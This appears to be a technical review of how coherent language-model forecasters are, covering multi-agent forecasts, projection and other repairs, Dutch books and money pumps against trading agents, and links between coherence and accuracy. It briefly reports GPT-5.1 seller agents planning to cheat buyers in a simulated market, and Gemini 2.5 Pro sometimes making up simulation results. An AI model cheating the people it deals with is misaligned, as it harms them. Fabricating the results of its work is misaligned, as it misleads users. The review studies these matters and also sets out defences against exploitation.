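The flotation case differs from the main experiment because the specialists' answers were not made coherent first. Each model answered a single question without seeing the alternatives. Kotawala collected such answers for 100 partitions, and all 100 had a positive residual. The smallest residuals were on familiar topics, such as the setting of the novel that wins the Pulitzer Prize, where the answers added up to 99.9%.

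Kotawala attributes the failure to specialists not seeing the constraints that link their questions. That explanation fits these 100 partitions better than the main experiment, in which projection had already applied the constraints to each model's answers. On the Polymarket partitions, the average residual was 0.312 without this projection and 0.098 with it, so most of the residual came from incoherence within each model and a smaller part from disagreement between models. For negations, projection reduced the residual only from 0.144 to 0.114.

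Kotawala also describes the flotation probabilities as well calibrated, but a single forecast can't show calibration, and the wider results suggest otherwise. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's average probability equals the share of events that happen. Exactly one outcome in each partition happens, so if all the specialists were calibrated, the totals would average about 100%. In the 100 test cases, 88 totals were above 100%, many by a wide margin, so at least some of the specialists must have given probabilities that were too high.

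These tests all assigned questions at random, which a real agent would not do. Kotawala therefore had Claude Haiku 4.5 act as planner for 20 partitions. The planner chose a specialist for each outcome and wrote that specialist some background. The average residual was 0.113, about half the 0.231 under random assignment, but the residual was still positive for all 20 partitions.

In a further test, Kotawala kept the planner's choice of specialists but removed its background notes, and the average residual rose to 0.519. It fell to 0.298 when the specialists saw the full list of outcomes and one another's earlier answers, and were told that the probabilities must add up to 1. The residual fell for 16 of the 20 partitions but did not reach zero for any of them. Kotawala did not find out why the initial 0.519 was more than twice the residual under random assignment.

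Seeing one another's answers may not be enough if all the specialists adjust at once. Suppose two specialists give the two possible results 60% each. Each then sees the other's answer and lowers its own to 40%. The total goes from 120% to 80%, so the residual is still 20 points. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened, but an agent could prevent it by having the specialists revise one at a time.

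### Which remedies work?

Kotawala compared four ways to repair the isolated specialists' answers.

| Remedy | Partitions | Average residual before | Average residual after | Residual still above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialist searches the web | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | 87% |
| The prompt describes the whole partition | 30 | 0.260 | 0.066 | 53% |
| Another model revises the assembled list | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | 15% |
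| Projection | 100 | 0.214 | 0 | 0% |

Web search left 20 of the 30 partitions no better or worse. One partition, about the world's population in mid-2027, accounts for about four fifths of the rise in the average. Every specialist found United Nations estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion and gave its own range a probability of around 70%, so the total went from 125% to 222%. Without that partition, search made almost no difference on average, so it is fairer to conclude that search didn't help than that it did harm.

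Listing the alternatives accounted for most of the improvement from changing the prompt. In a similar test on 100 partitions, with a slightly different group of models, this alone reduced the average residual from 0.235 to 0.090. Adding an instruction that the probabilities must sum to 1 reduced it to 0.081, a difference that chance could explain. A specialist can follow that instruction only if it can predict the others' answers.

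A planner with tools, which could consult specialists repeatedly and then submit the final list itself, did much better. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner, the average residual was below 0.01. With GPT-5.5, it was zero in all 200 runs, but the planner made six to seven times as many specialist calls as simple routing. The extra calls may not be what made the answers coherent, because this setup resembles joint elicitation, in which one model sees every outcome and chooses every number.

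Projection needs no further model calls. In the flotation case, it subtracts a quarter of the excess, or 37.5 percentage points, from each probability. If this would make a probability negative, projection sets it to zero and takes the remainder from the others. The method is older than language models. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* used repeated projections to reconcile a panel's forecasts. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) applies the geometry of the coherent set to merging experts' forecasts and to eliciting language models' beliefs.

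Projection's perfect score is guaranteed, because the residual is the distance to the coherent set and projection moves the probabilities into that set. Projection also had an advantage over the other methods, since Kotawala gave it the constraints explicitly while they had to work from ordinary language. Some agents record their questions in a structured form that makes the constraints clear, but others leave the links in free text, where someone would first have to discover that two questions were related. Kotawala leaves that problem for later work.

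Projection also doesn't show which probabilities are right. It turns the flotation answers into 1.5%, 35.5%, 29.5% and 33.5%, while dividing each answer by 2.5 gives about 16%, 29%, 27% and 28%. Both lists are coherent, but projection cuts Claude's 39% for one sector to 1.5% only because the other three models gave high numbers. Projection improves the Brier score whatever happens, but a user might still reasonably prefer the second list.

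### What does the incoherence cost?

To estimate the practical cost, Kotawala simulated a bettor who divides a fixed sum among the events in a set in proportion to the assembled probabilities. At any given odds, the payoff is proportional to the share placed on the event that happens, so a bettor who put 20% of the money on it receives twice as much as one who put 10%.

Kotawala measured the difference in *nats*, the units of the natural logarithm. A gain of one nat multiplies the payoff by about 2.72. Projecting the probabilities before betting gained an average of 0.115 nats per bet over 1,770 bets, which raises the payoff by about 12% per bet. The gain was zero for the half of the bets with the smallest residuals and 0.221 nats for the quarter with the largest.

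This is lost return relative to a bettor who had corrected the probabilities first. Nobody traded against the agent in the simulation, so no opponent took its money.

The loss from incoherence nearly disappeared when the bettor used rules that correct incoherent probabilities themselves. With two such rules, projection added only 0.006 nats, or 0.6%, which was too little to distinguish from zero. That figure covers the 1,252 bets in which exactly one event happened, while the 0.115 also includes the other 518 bets, counted as zero. On the same 1,252 bets, the gain under proportional betting was 0.168 nats, so the rules differ by more than 0.115 and 0.006 suggest.

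A bettor who divides money in proportion to the stated probabilities already makes the shares add up to 100%. For a partition, the simulation therefore compares two ways to correct the probabilities, dividing them by their total or projecting them, so even the larger figure doesn't measure the loss from incoherence alone. In the flotation case, the bettor who used division would put about 16% of the money on Claude's sector, and the bettor who used projection would put 1.5%. If that sector won, projection would return about a tenth as much as division. Projection did better on average with the original models, but with the more capable ones its gain of 0.107 nats on partitions could have been due to chance.

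### Teams of agents that talk to each other

Kotawala's specialists mostly worked alone, and most of the routing was simulated. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a working commercial agent. Later studies of agents that communicate have examined their decisions rather than the coherence of their probabilities. They also find that a group can differ from its members.

Flint and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or reverse a model's preferences. The effects did not grow steadily with group size, so a test with three agents may be a poor guide to how thirty will behave.

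Discussion might make a team's probabilities more coherent by bringing the agents to a shared view, but that view may not reflect their private judgments. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents that saw ambiguous public signals from their peers sometimes misjudged the others' private views and publicly agreed on outcomes that the group did not privately support. Such a team could report a coherent forecast that few of its members would have given alone.

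In safety research, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a parallel argument that a system can be unsafe even if every agent in it is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organizations that deploy several agents together to test how the agents interact, even if each has passed its own evaluation. A similar test for probabilities would apply the negation, ordering and partition checks to the numbers the whole system acts on.

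## Can an adversary profit from an agent's incoherence?

Gemini's two election answers allow an arbitrage profit of 0.025 per unit of total stake, but nobody has earned it. Andrews and Sarkar likewise treat the profits in their stock experiment as a measure of incoherence rather than financial returns, because nobody could trade on the forecasts. Even if an agent trades at its stated probabilities, an arbitrageur can profit only under certain conditions.

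### What a real Dutch book needs

An adversary can profit from an agent's incoherence only if the agent quotes binding prices on related events. In the extreme case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as *forced betting*, the agent must post prices, and an opponent chooses the size and direction of every bet. A market maker, who offers prices to anyone, is close to this case, but an agent that uses forecasts to plan a holiday is not.

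For the adversary to profit, the agent also has to take the losing side, since the same prices guarantee a gain on the other side. This is why bookmakers, who sell bets, set odds that add up to more than 100%. Most of the models that Cho and Koshiyama tested also gave totals above 100%, so an agent built on one of them would be at more risk buying bets than selling them.

An arbitrageur also depends on the agent not keeping track of its trades. After buying the first election contract for 0.50, an agent with a record of its trades can work out that buying the second would bring the total cost to 1.05 for a payout of 1. Ordinary code can make this check before every trade by calculating the agent's total gain or loss in each possible outcome, as long as someone has specified how the contracts are related. Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs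 across conversations.

The stakes must be large enough to justify the arbitrageur's effort. Capping the agent's total exposure limits its loss, and so does changing the price after each trade. If an agent ran the kind of automated market maker described earlier and paid traders $1,000 for each unit of improvement in the logarithmic score, an arbitrageur could extract only about $2.50 from Gemini's election prices.

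Finally, an adversary has to find the conflict in the agent's probabilities. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, argue that a bookmaker need not know the agent's beliefs, because trial and error may turn up bets that the agent will accept. With a language model, an arbitrageur may be able to search for conflicts before approaching an agent built on it. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B, for example, and its answers rarely changed between runs. Catonini and Lanzani add that an agent in a financial market may assemble a losing set of assets without a bookmaker.

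### Fees and spreads

Trading costs can exceed the profit. Polymarket charges a fee of

number of contracts × rate × p(1 − p),

where p is the contract's price. Only the *taker*, who accepts an offer that is already waiting, pays it. Polymarket sets the rate at 0.07 for contracts on cryptocurrencies and charges nothing for those on geopolitics. At a price of 0.50 and a rate of 0.07, the fee is 0.0175 per contract.

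Traders also face a spread, the gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell. Spreads vary by contract, so the table uses one cent throughout. The agent buys at half a cent below its stated probability and sells at half a cent above it. The table shows the arbitrageur's guaranteed result per contract traded, for contracts priced near 0.50.

| | GPT-OSS-120B, stock returns | Gemini 2.5 Pro, election | Mistral Small 3.2, stock returns |
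|---|---|---|---|
| Before costs | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.199 |
| After a fee at the 0.07 rate | −0.015 | 0.008 | 0.182 |
| After a one-cent spread | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.194 |
| After both | −0.020 | 0.003 | 0.177 |

The fee alone is about eight times the average profit of 0.0021 against GPT-OSS-120B. It shrinks as prices approach 0 or 1, but it is smaller than that profit only for contracts priced below about 3 cents or above 97. Neither cost reduces the profit against Mistral Small 3.2 by much.

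Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule*, as of April 2026, sets the taker's fee at 0.10% of the amount paid, or 0.0005 on a 50-cent contract. This lower fee would take only a quarter of the profit against GPT-OSS-120B, the more coherent model, but the assumed spread would still eliminate the rest.

Averages also understate what an arbitrageur could earn by choosing when to trade. The profit against GPT-OSS-120B was at least 0.005 on 15 of the 100 stock-days, which can be identified with the linear program before any bet is placed. An arbitrageur whose only trading cost was the one-cent spread could trade on those stock-days and skip the rest.

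Trading costs could exceed the smallest of these profits. River Markets, a company that sells trading services, reports that a 50,000-contract order on the prediction market Kalshi cost $598 in fees. The order also used up the cheapest offers and raised the price by 0.11 cents, adding at most $55 to the cost. A book of 50,000 contracts would earn about $105 against GPT-OSS-120B, $1,250 against Gemini's election prices and almost $10,000 against Mistral Small 3.2.

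The election book also ties up the arbitrageur's money until the vote. It returns 5.3%, or about 2.6% a year over two years, so the arbitrageur would earn more from a savings account if it paid 3%.

### Quoting separate buying and selling prices

An agent can remove a Dutch book without working out which of its probabilities is wrong. Suppose it buys each contract at h below its stated probability and sells at h above it. The arbitrageur then makes h less on each contract. Since the stakes in the best book add up to one contract, the guaranteed profit falls by h, and it disappears once h reaches the original profit.

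For Gemini's election answers, h has to be 0.025. The agent then pays at most 0.475 for the contract on a Democrat and 0.525 for the contract on anyone else. An arbitrageur who sells the agent both contracts at those prices collects 1 and pays out 1.

This protection requires a wider spread the more incoherent the model is. An agent using GPT-OSS-120B would need a spread of about 0.4 cents for the average stock-day and more than 2 cents for the worst. An agent using Mistral Small 3.2 would need 40 cents on average. It might buy at 30 cents and sell at 70, and few people would trade at those prices. The designer also has to guess how incoherent the agent will be on questions not yet asked, and linked questions can make the required spread wider.

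### Circular preferences

Agents can also lose money because of their preferences. Suppose a travel-booking agent prefers flight A to flight B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange a ticket for one it prefers. It starts with A and pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It now has its original ticket and $3 less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper connected both kinds of exploitation to language models in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), which also proposes repairs. Andrews reports their observation that someone can construct a Dutch book against a model with incoherent probabilities and a money pump against one with circular preferences. Either construction shows that there is a set of trades, each acceptable according to the model's answers, that together lose money, but an adversary profits only by getting an agent to make them.

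The travel program could defend itself with foresight, by recognising that the three swaps lead back to flight A and refusing the first one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this simple pump but argues that other versions work on agents who look ahead. He also rejects the reply that an agent can escape by making a plan and sticking to it. An agent that handles each exchange in a new chat has neither defence unless its software supplies a record of the earlier exchanges.

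*There are no coherence theorems* objects to treating money pumps as guaranteed by a theorem. The standard expected utility theorem shows that preferences obeying certain axioms fit the theory, but it does not cover exploitation. De Finetti's theorem does connect incoherent probabilities to sure losses, so the objection matters more for preferences than for stated probabilities.

Andrews describes how to find circular preferences from purchases alone. Suppose an agent spends $10 a day on coffee and tea.

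| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Agent buys | Cost of that basket | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $10 | $8 |

Each day, the agent chose the more expensive of the two baskets. A trader who bought the $8 basket each day and sold the agent the $10 one would make $4 over the two days and would have bought and sold the same goods overall. Money pump indices measure this kind of gain.

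A related index measures how much the agent's budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. It is 1 for consistent choices and 0.8 here. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found averages above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 in choices about risk, time, social preferences and food, higher than those for people in comparable experiments. Those tests used two goods and a limited number of budgets, so there were few chances for a contradiction. In another study that Andrews cites, telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent.

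*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which newer models have replaced. The tested models' choices were generally free of cycles, and all the exceptions came from versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions. An agent's designer would normally choose one of these versions, but on this evidence money pumps would seldom have worked even on them.

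### Bets before and after the evidence

In the Dutch books so far, the arbitrageur placed all the bets at once. An arbitrageur who bets at different times can also profit from an agent whose probabilities are coherent at every moment but change in a way that contradicts its announced plan. The philosopher David Lewis devised this argument, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973.

Suppose an agent gives a rocket test a 50% chance of success and says that, if the test succeeds, the chance of a launch this year will be 80%. In fact, it raises its probability only to 60% after a success. An arbitrageur who knows this sells the agent three contracts before the test, all at fair prices by the agent's own probabilities:

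- a contract that pays 1 if the test succeeds and the launch happens this year, for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- a contract that pays 0.80 if the test fails, for 0.40
- a contract that pays 0.20 if the test succeeds, for 0.10

If the test succeeds, the arbitrageur then buys a contract on the launch from the agent for 0.60.

| Agent's gains and losses | Test fails | Test succeeds, launch this year | Test succeeds, no launch this year |
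|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the three contracts | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Payouts from the three contracts | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Price received for the later contract | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Payout owed on the later contract | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The first two contracts amount to the agent buying the launch contract for 0.80, with a refund if the test fails. If the test succeeds, the arbitrageur buys it back for 0.60, and the agent loses 0.20. The third contract spreads that loss so that the agent loses the same amount whether or not the test succeeds.

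The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that this works only if the agent's departure from its plan is settled in advance. If the agent's probability moved to 90% after a success, an arbitrageur who completed the same trades would lose 0.20. An unplanned change of mind does not by itself create a Dutch book. A language model may be easier to predict than a person, because the arbitrageur can tell a copy of the model that the test has succeeded and see what it answers. If those answers vary from run to run, the profit is no longer certain.

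A simpler sign that an agent can be exploited is a probability that will move in the same direction whatever the news. If an agent gives a candidate a 50% chance today but will give 60% after a bad poll and 70% after a good one, an arbitrageur can pay it $0.50 today for a contract that pays $1 if the candidate wins, then sell the contract back after the poll for at least $0.60. Catonini and Lanzani prove that an agent is protected from every series of bets on which it could lose but not gain if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Such an agent's current probabilities are always a weighted average of the ones it might hold next.

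An agent with coherent probabilities that updates by Bayes' rule avoids a guaranteed loss even if it misjudges how strong the evidence is, but it can still lose on average. Suppose a news agency correctly reports whether a claim is true 80% of the time, and two websites copy its report. An agent that starts at 50% and treats the websites as independent will become about 94% confident in what they say. An arbitrageur sells it a contract for 0.90 that pays 1 if the report is right. The agent gains 0.10 when the report is right and loses 0.90 when it is wrong, so it loses 0.10 on average, whether the claim is true or false.

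The agent might win any single such bet, but over 1,000 of them on separate reports it would almost certainly lose about 100 in total. Catonini and Lanzani note that a population whose members do not share their experience suffers the same losses. Many chats with one model resemble such a population. To avoid losing on average as well, an agent must also know how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

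### How well do models update?

Filbry and colleagues compared models' updates with Bayes' rule in two tasks. In a game of 20 Questions, the model had to identify an animal. In *ProteinWorld*, it chose experiments to find out which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. The ProteinWorld prompt gave the starting probabilities and described how each class behaved in each experiment, so a program could calculate the right answer. In 20 Questions, the program combined the model's own estimates of how likely each reply was, so the comparison tested only whether the model's probabilities were consistent with each other.

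They measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the program's. If the model offered odds at its own probabilities, a Kelly bettor who knew the program's probabilities would increase the logarithm of their wealth by this divergence on average. Unlike a Dutch book, this strategy doesn't guarantee a profit, and it requires better probabilities than the model's.

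Without reasoning, all five models tested (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6) drifted far from Bayes' rule after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability that was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than the one given by a program that chose its own experiments and updated correctly. The newer models often identified the most likely protein class but gave it too much or too little probability.

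Reasoning removed most of the error. The three newer models came close to the exact answer in the simple version of ProteinWorld, regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as successfully as the program did. In 20 Questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic slips.

A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, but without a way to run one it sometimes made up the results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the program again.

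An arbitrageur who bets before and after the evidence arrives would therefore find little to exploit in a reasoning model that has the relevant probabilities and, where necessary, a computer. But news about elections or companies does not come with such probabilities, and the models in Cho and Koshiyama's test, which used ordinary scenarios, often moved their estimates in the wrong direction. ProteinWorld also put all the earlier evidence in one prompt, while an agent that trades over several months may not see the probabilities it stated earlier.

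### What has caused losses in tests of trading?

Rabinowicz describes Dutch books and money pumps as ways a clever bookie could exploit someone without knowing more than they do. By this standard, an agent that loses to a better forecaster has not lost through incoherence.

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a simulated asset market where agents profited by forecasting better. Six agents forecast an asset's price over 50 periods, and higher forecasts raised the actual price. The asset was worth 60 based on its dividends, but some groups drove the price above 300. When models shared a market, the more advanced ones learned to follow the trends that weaker models created, and they earned more. Saxena and colleagues call this exploitation, but they did not offer the agents conflicting bets. They also paid each agent according to its own forecasting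 error, so one agent's earnings did not come out of another's.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, found a clearer case of agents taking advantage of each other. GPT-5.1 agents traded expert services, such as repairs, where only the seller knows what the buyer needs. A thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and always works, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only small problems, which are half of all problems. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer.

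In one version of the market, sellers must charge for the treatment they provide. If they charge 7 for the thorough treatment and 3 for the cheap one, they earn 1 either way and have no reason to cheat, so the buyer can expect to gain 5. If they charge 6 and 4, the average price is the same, but they earn nothing on the thorough treatment and 2 on the cheap one. A selfish seller will then always provide the cheap one, and the buyer's expected gain falls to 1.

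The GPT-5.1 buyers considered how high the prices were but not the incentives they gave sellers. Sellers intended to cheat unless they were instructed to care about the buyers or overall efficiency. The buyers lost because they predicted the sellers' behaviour badly, and coherent probabilities would not have prevented their losses.

Other losses came from plain mistakes. Kimi K2.5 lost money in *KellyBench* on an accidental bet, without an opponent choosing contracts to exploit it. Kotawala estimated a cost of incoherence, but in a simulation without an arbitrageur.

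Neither these studies nor the tests of stated probabilities document a deployed agent losing money to a Dutch book. Such a loss could easily go unnoticed. If an arbitrageur sold an agent the two election contracts through different accounts, each trade would look reasonable given the agent's forecast, and one of the contracts would pay out.

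## Are more coherent forecasts more accurate?

Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones reduces the total squared error, whichever outcomes occur. De Finetti studied this for squared error, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved it for a wide range of accuracy measures in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. The theorem compares a forecaster with a corrected version of itself, so experiments are needed to determine whether a more coherent forecaster is more accurate than a different, less coherent one.

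### Why projection always helps

The nearest coherent pair to Gemini's election answers, 0.50 and 0.55, is 0.475 and 0.525.

| Outcome | Total squared error before | Total squared error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins | 0.50² + 0.55² = 0.5525 | 0.525² + 0.525² = 0.55125 | 0.00125 |
| Someone else wins | 0.50² + 0.45² = 0.4525 | 0.475² + 0.475² = 0.45125 | 0.00125 |

The proof uses the geometry of the coherent set. Let q be the list of stated probabilities, π the nearest coherent list, and w the list of 1s and 0s for the actual outcome. The total squared error is the squared distance from q to w, and it expands to

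‖q − w‖² = ‖q − π‖² + ‖π − w‖² − 2(q − π)·(w − π).

The product (q − π)·(w − π) cannot be positive. If it were, the directions from π to q and from π to w would be less than a right angle apart, so a small step from π towards w would bring us closer to q. That step would stay inside the coherent set, because a convex set contains the whole line between any two of its points. Then π would not have been the nearest coherent list. It follows that

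‖q − w‖² − ‖π − w‖² ≥ ‖q − π‖².

Projection therefore reduces the total error by at least the squared distance it moves the probabilities. In the election case, the reduction is at least 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125.

The reduction can be larger when the broken rule is an inequality. Gemini gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass and an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. Projection changes both probabilities to 70%. The total error falls by 0.22 if Russia controls at least 70% but less than 75%, and by 0.02 otherwise.

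A coherent list cannot be improved in this way. Suppose that, in every outcome, a list g had no more squared error than a coherent list f. The difference between their squared errors is linear in the outcome point w, because the ‖w‖² terms cancel. So g would also be at least as close as f to every weighted average of the outcome points. Since f is coherent, it is one of those averages, and its distance from itself is zero. The distance from g to f must therefore also be zero, so g equals f.

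A list of probabilities is thus incoherent exactly when some other list is more accurate whatever happens, which is also exactly when a Dutch book exists against it. This gives an agent a reason to be coherent even if it never bets. If its probabilities are incoherent, it won't lose money to a Dutch book, but its forecasts will still have more error than they need to.

Predd and colleagues prove the result for every continuous *proper* scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but 0.47 for reporting 65%.

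Each proper scoring rule measures distance in its own way, so the nearest coherent list can differ between rules. If a forecaster gives an event 89% and its opposite 1%, the squared-error correction is 94% and 6%, while the logarithmic one is about 96.6% and 3.4%. Hess and Levine's version of the theorem also gives the size of the gain from correcting, which is at least the distance to the nearest coherent list. For Gemini's election answers under the logarithmic score, that distance is the scoring-rule violation of 0.0025 calculated earlier.

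A forecaster can benefit from enforcing only some of the rules of probability. Dragonevskiy points out that the proof works for any closed convex set that contains all the outcome points. For example, projecting an answer that breaks the negation rule onto the set of lists that satisfy it reduces the total squared error, even if the result breaks other rules. This is useful for long lists of questions, where checking full coherence can take too long.

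### Limits of the guarantee

Projection lowers the total error but may raise the error on a single question. If a Democrat wins, it raises the squared error on the first election question from 0.25 to about 0.276 and lowers it on the second from about 0.303 to about 0.276. Someone who asked only about the Democrat would have been better off with the original answer.

Projection also doesn't account for which of the original answers was more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a forecaster who assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, projection makes the first forecast, which was exactly right, less accurate.

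A tester who has a forecaster's answers but no outcomes can't tell which answer is at fault. Kato (2026) proves in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that the answers to related questions never show that the answers to one chosen question are miscalibrated, unless that question is about something certain or impossible.

The guarantee also holds only if the questions are related in the way the tester assumes. One of the negation pairs discussed earlier asked whether Elon Musk would be removed as Tesla's chief executive and whether he would still hold the post. A forecaster might give these 30% and 50%, leaving 20% for a resignation. A program that treated the questions as opposites would raise the probabilities to 40% and 60%. If Musk then resigned, the total squared error would be 0.52 instead of 0.34.

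Correcting a small incoherence improves accuracy very little. For an event and its opposite, projecting the two probabilities onto the nearest pair that sums to 1 lowers the Brier score by the square of the arbitrage profit. Gemini's election answers allow a profit of 0.025, so projection lowers the Brier score by only 0.000625.

### Do more coherent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues compared the forecasters' violations with their Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known. They left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with larger scoring-rule violations tended to be less accurate.

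| Check | Correlation on market questions | Correlation on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Ordering | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And plus or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Split or | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Average over a condition | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

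With the noise-based measure, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. The correlations for negation, the simplest check, had opposite signs on the two sets of questions. The conditional checks had the highest correlations, but with ten checks and only a handful of forecasters, some high correlations would appear by chance.

Better models may simply be better at everything, including arithmetic and forecasting. As a comparison, Paleka and colleagues used the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam that doesn't test forecasting. The error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, so the combined coherence score correlated a little more strongly with them than the exam did.

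In the stock experiment, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between arbitrage profit and Brier score across 15 models. This correlation is strong, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. Several models were trained on data from after the test dates, so they may have remembered some of the outcomes, which would make them both more accurate and more coherent. Next-day returns are also so hard to predict that a model can be about as accurate as possible by reporting past frequencies, which also keeps it coherent. Coherence might be a weaker guide to accuracy on questions where knowledge and judgment matter more.

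*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, from FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasting, reports a similar correlation for agents that research a question before answering. Nine agents each forecast the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The questions had already resolved, but the agents used a frozen copy of the web that showed only what was available before they resolved. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 came first on both measures, and one built on Claude Sonnet 5 came last on both.

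However, FutureSearch measures something broader than coherence. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These numbers are coherent, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88% chance that it will invade Austria. FutureSearch has a language model check an agent's forecasts for implausible combinations like this and revise them. The agent's score is how far the reviewer moves each forecast on average, which was 0.96 percentage points for the Opus 5 agent and 2.04 for the Sonnet 5 agent.

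The reviewer needs some knowledge of Austria to recognize that the Austria forecast is absurd. The score therefore partly measures how far an agent's forecasts are from what a well-informed model would rate as plausible, which is likely to be related to accuracy. The 0.85 is evidence that a second model can identify weak forecasters before the results are in, but only indirect evidence about coherence. Some of the nine agents share a model and differ only in their settings or software, so they are not nine independent cases.

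FutureSearch uses this broader measure because, it reports, frontier agents rarely fail the plain logical checks. That may be true of its own agents, but not of every system that does research. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and asked it separately for the probabilities of events and their opposites. The average squared difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 100% was 0.047, a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1.

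Coherence also distinguishes more pairs of forecasters than accuracy does. In the FutureSearch study, the difference in consistency was statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, against 22 for the Brier score. In the stock experiment, the figures were 101 of 105 for arbitrage profit and 32 for the Brier score. Coherence avoids the noise in outcomes, which can make a good forecast look bad when something unlikely happens. But the length of an agent's answers might also distinguish all 36 pairs without showing which agent forecasts better. The case for ranking forecasters by coherence therefore depends on its correlation with accuracy, which is weakest among agents of similar ability, where it is most needed. Four of FutureSearch's agents had Brier scores within 0.004 of each other, too close to tell whether consistency ranked them correctly.

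Incoherence can sometimes prove that a forecaster is inaccurate before any outcomes are known. If a forecaster is calibrated on a set of questions and on their opposites, its average answers equal the frequencies of the events, and those frequencies add up to 100%. If the average answers add up to 110% instead, a result in Kato implies that the calibration error averaged over the two sets of answers is at least 5 percentage points, whatever the outcomes. Kato applied more elaborate versions of this test to four text classifiers, including the decision model Jev, on two data sets. In the seven cases that went forward to the main test, the lower bounds on calibration error ranged from 2.9 to 19.4 percentage points. A lower bound of zero would not have shown that a classifier was calibrated.

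### What has correcting forecasts gained?

Paleka and colleagues built *ArbitrageForecaster*, which uses arbitrage to correct a model's forecasts. It takes a question, writes a related one, such as its negation, and asks the underlying model about both. It then calculates the coherent probabilities that an arbitrageur would move the two answers to, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. It can repeat the process on its corrected answers, but each round of the negation check can double the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds take up to 2⁴ = 16 forecasts to produce a single answer.

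With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, this method made forecasts more coherent on the checks it used, especially negation. But Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement in accuracy or on other checks. The method does not guarantee coherence even on a check it uses. If a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% to three successive rewordings of a question, averaging each answer with the next changes the first two to 55% and 65%, which still disagree.

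The lack of any gain in accuracy is consistent with the projection theorem, because the theorem covers the total error on both questions and the researchers scored only the original one. If the model forecasts the generated question less accurately than the original, the correction adjusts the more accurate forecast towards consistency with the less accurate one.

Yuan and colleagues ran a larger comparison, using their GPT-5.1 forecaster on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each one, making groups that averaged about seven questions. Simple projection lowered the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%, from 0.1517 to 0.1474. (Kotawala found a reduction of about 5.5% from projection inside multi-part agents.) Projection helped even though it mixed in GPT-5.1's less accurate forecasts on the opposite questions, which had a Brier score of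 0.176.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to reconcile each group of forecasts, given GPT-5.1's reasoning for every answer. They tested several variants to see what made a difference.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in negation and partition violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, without a training penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% |
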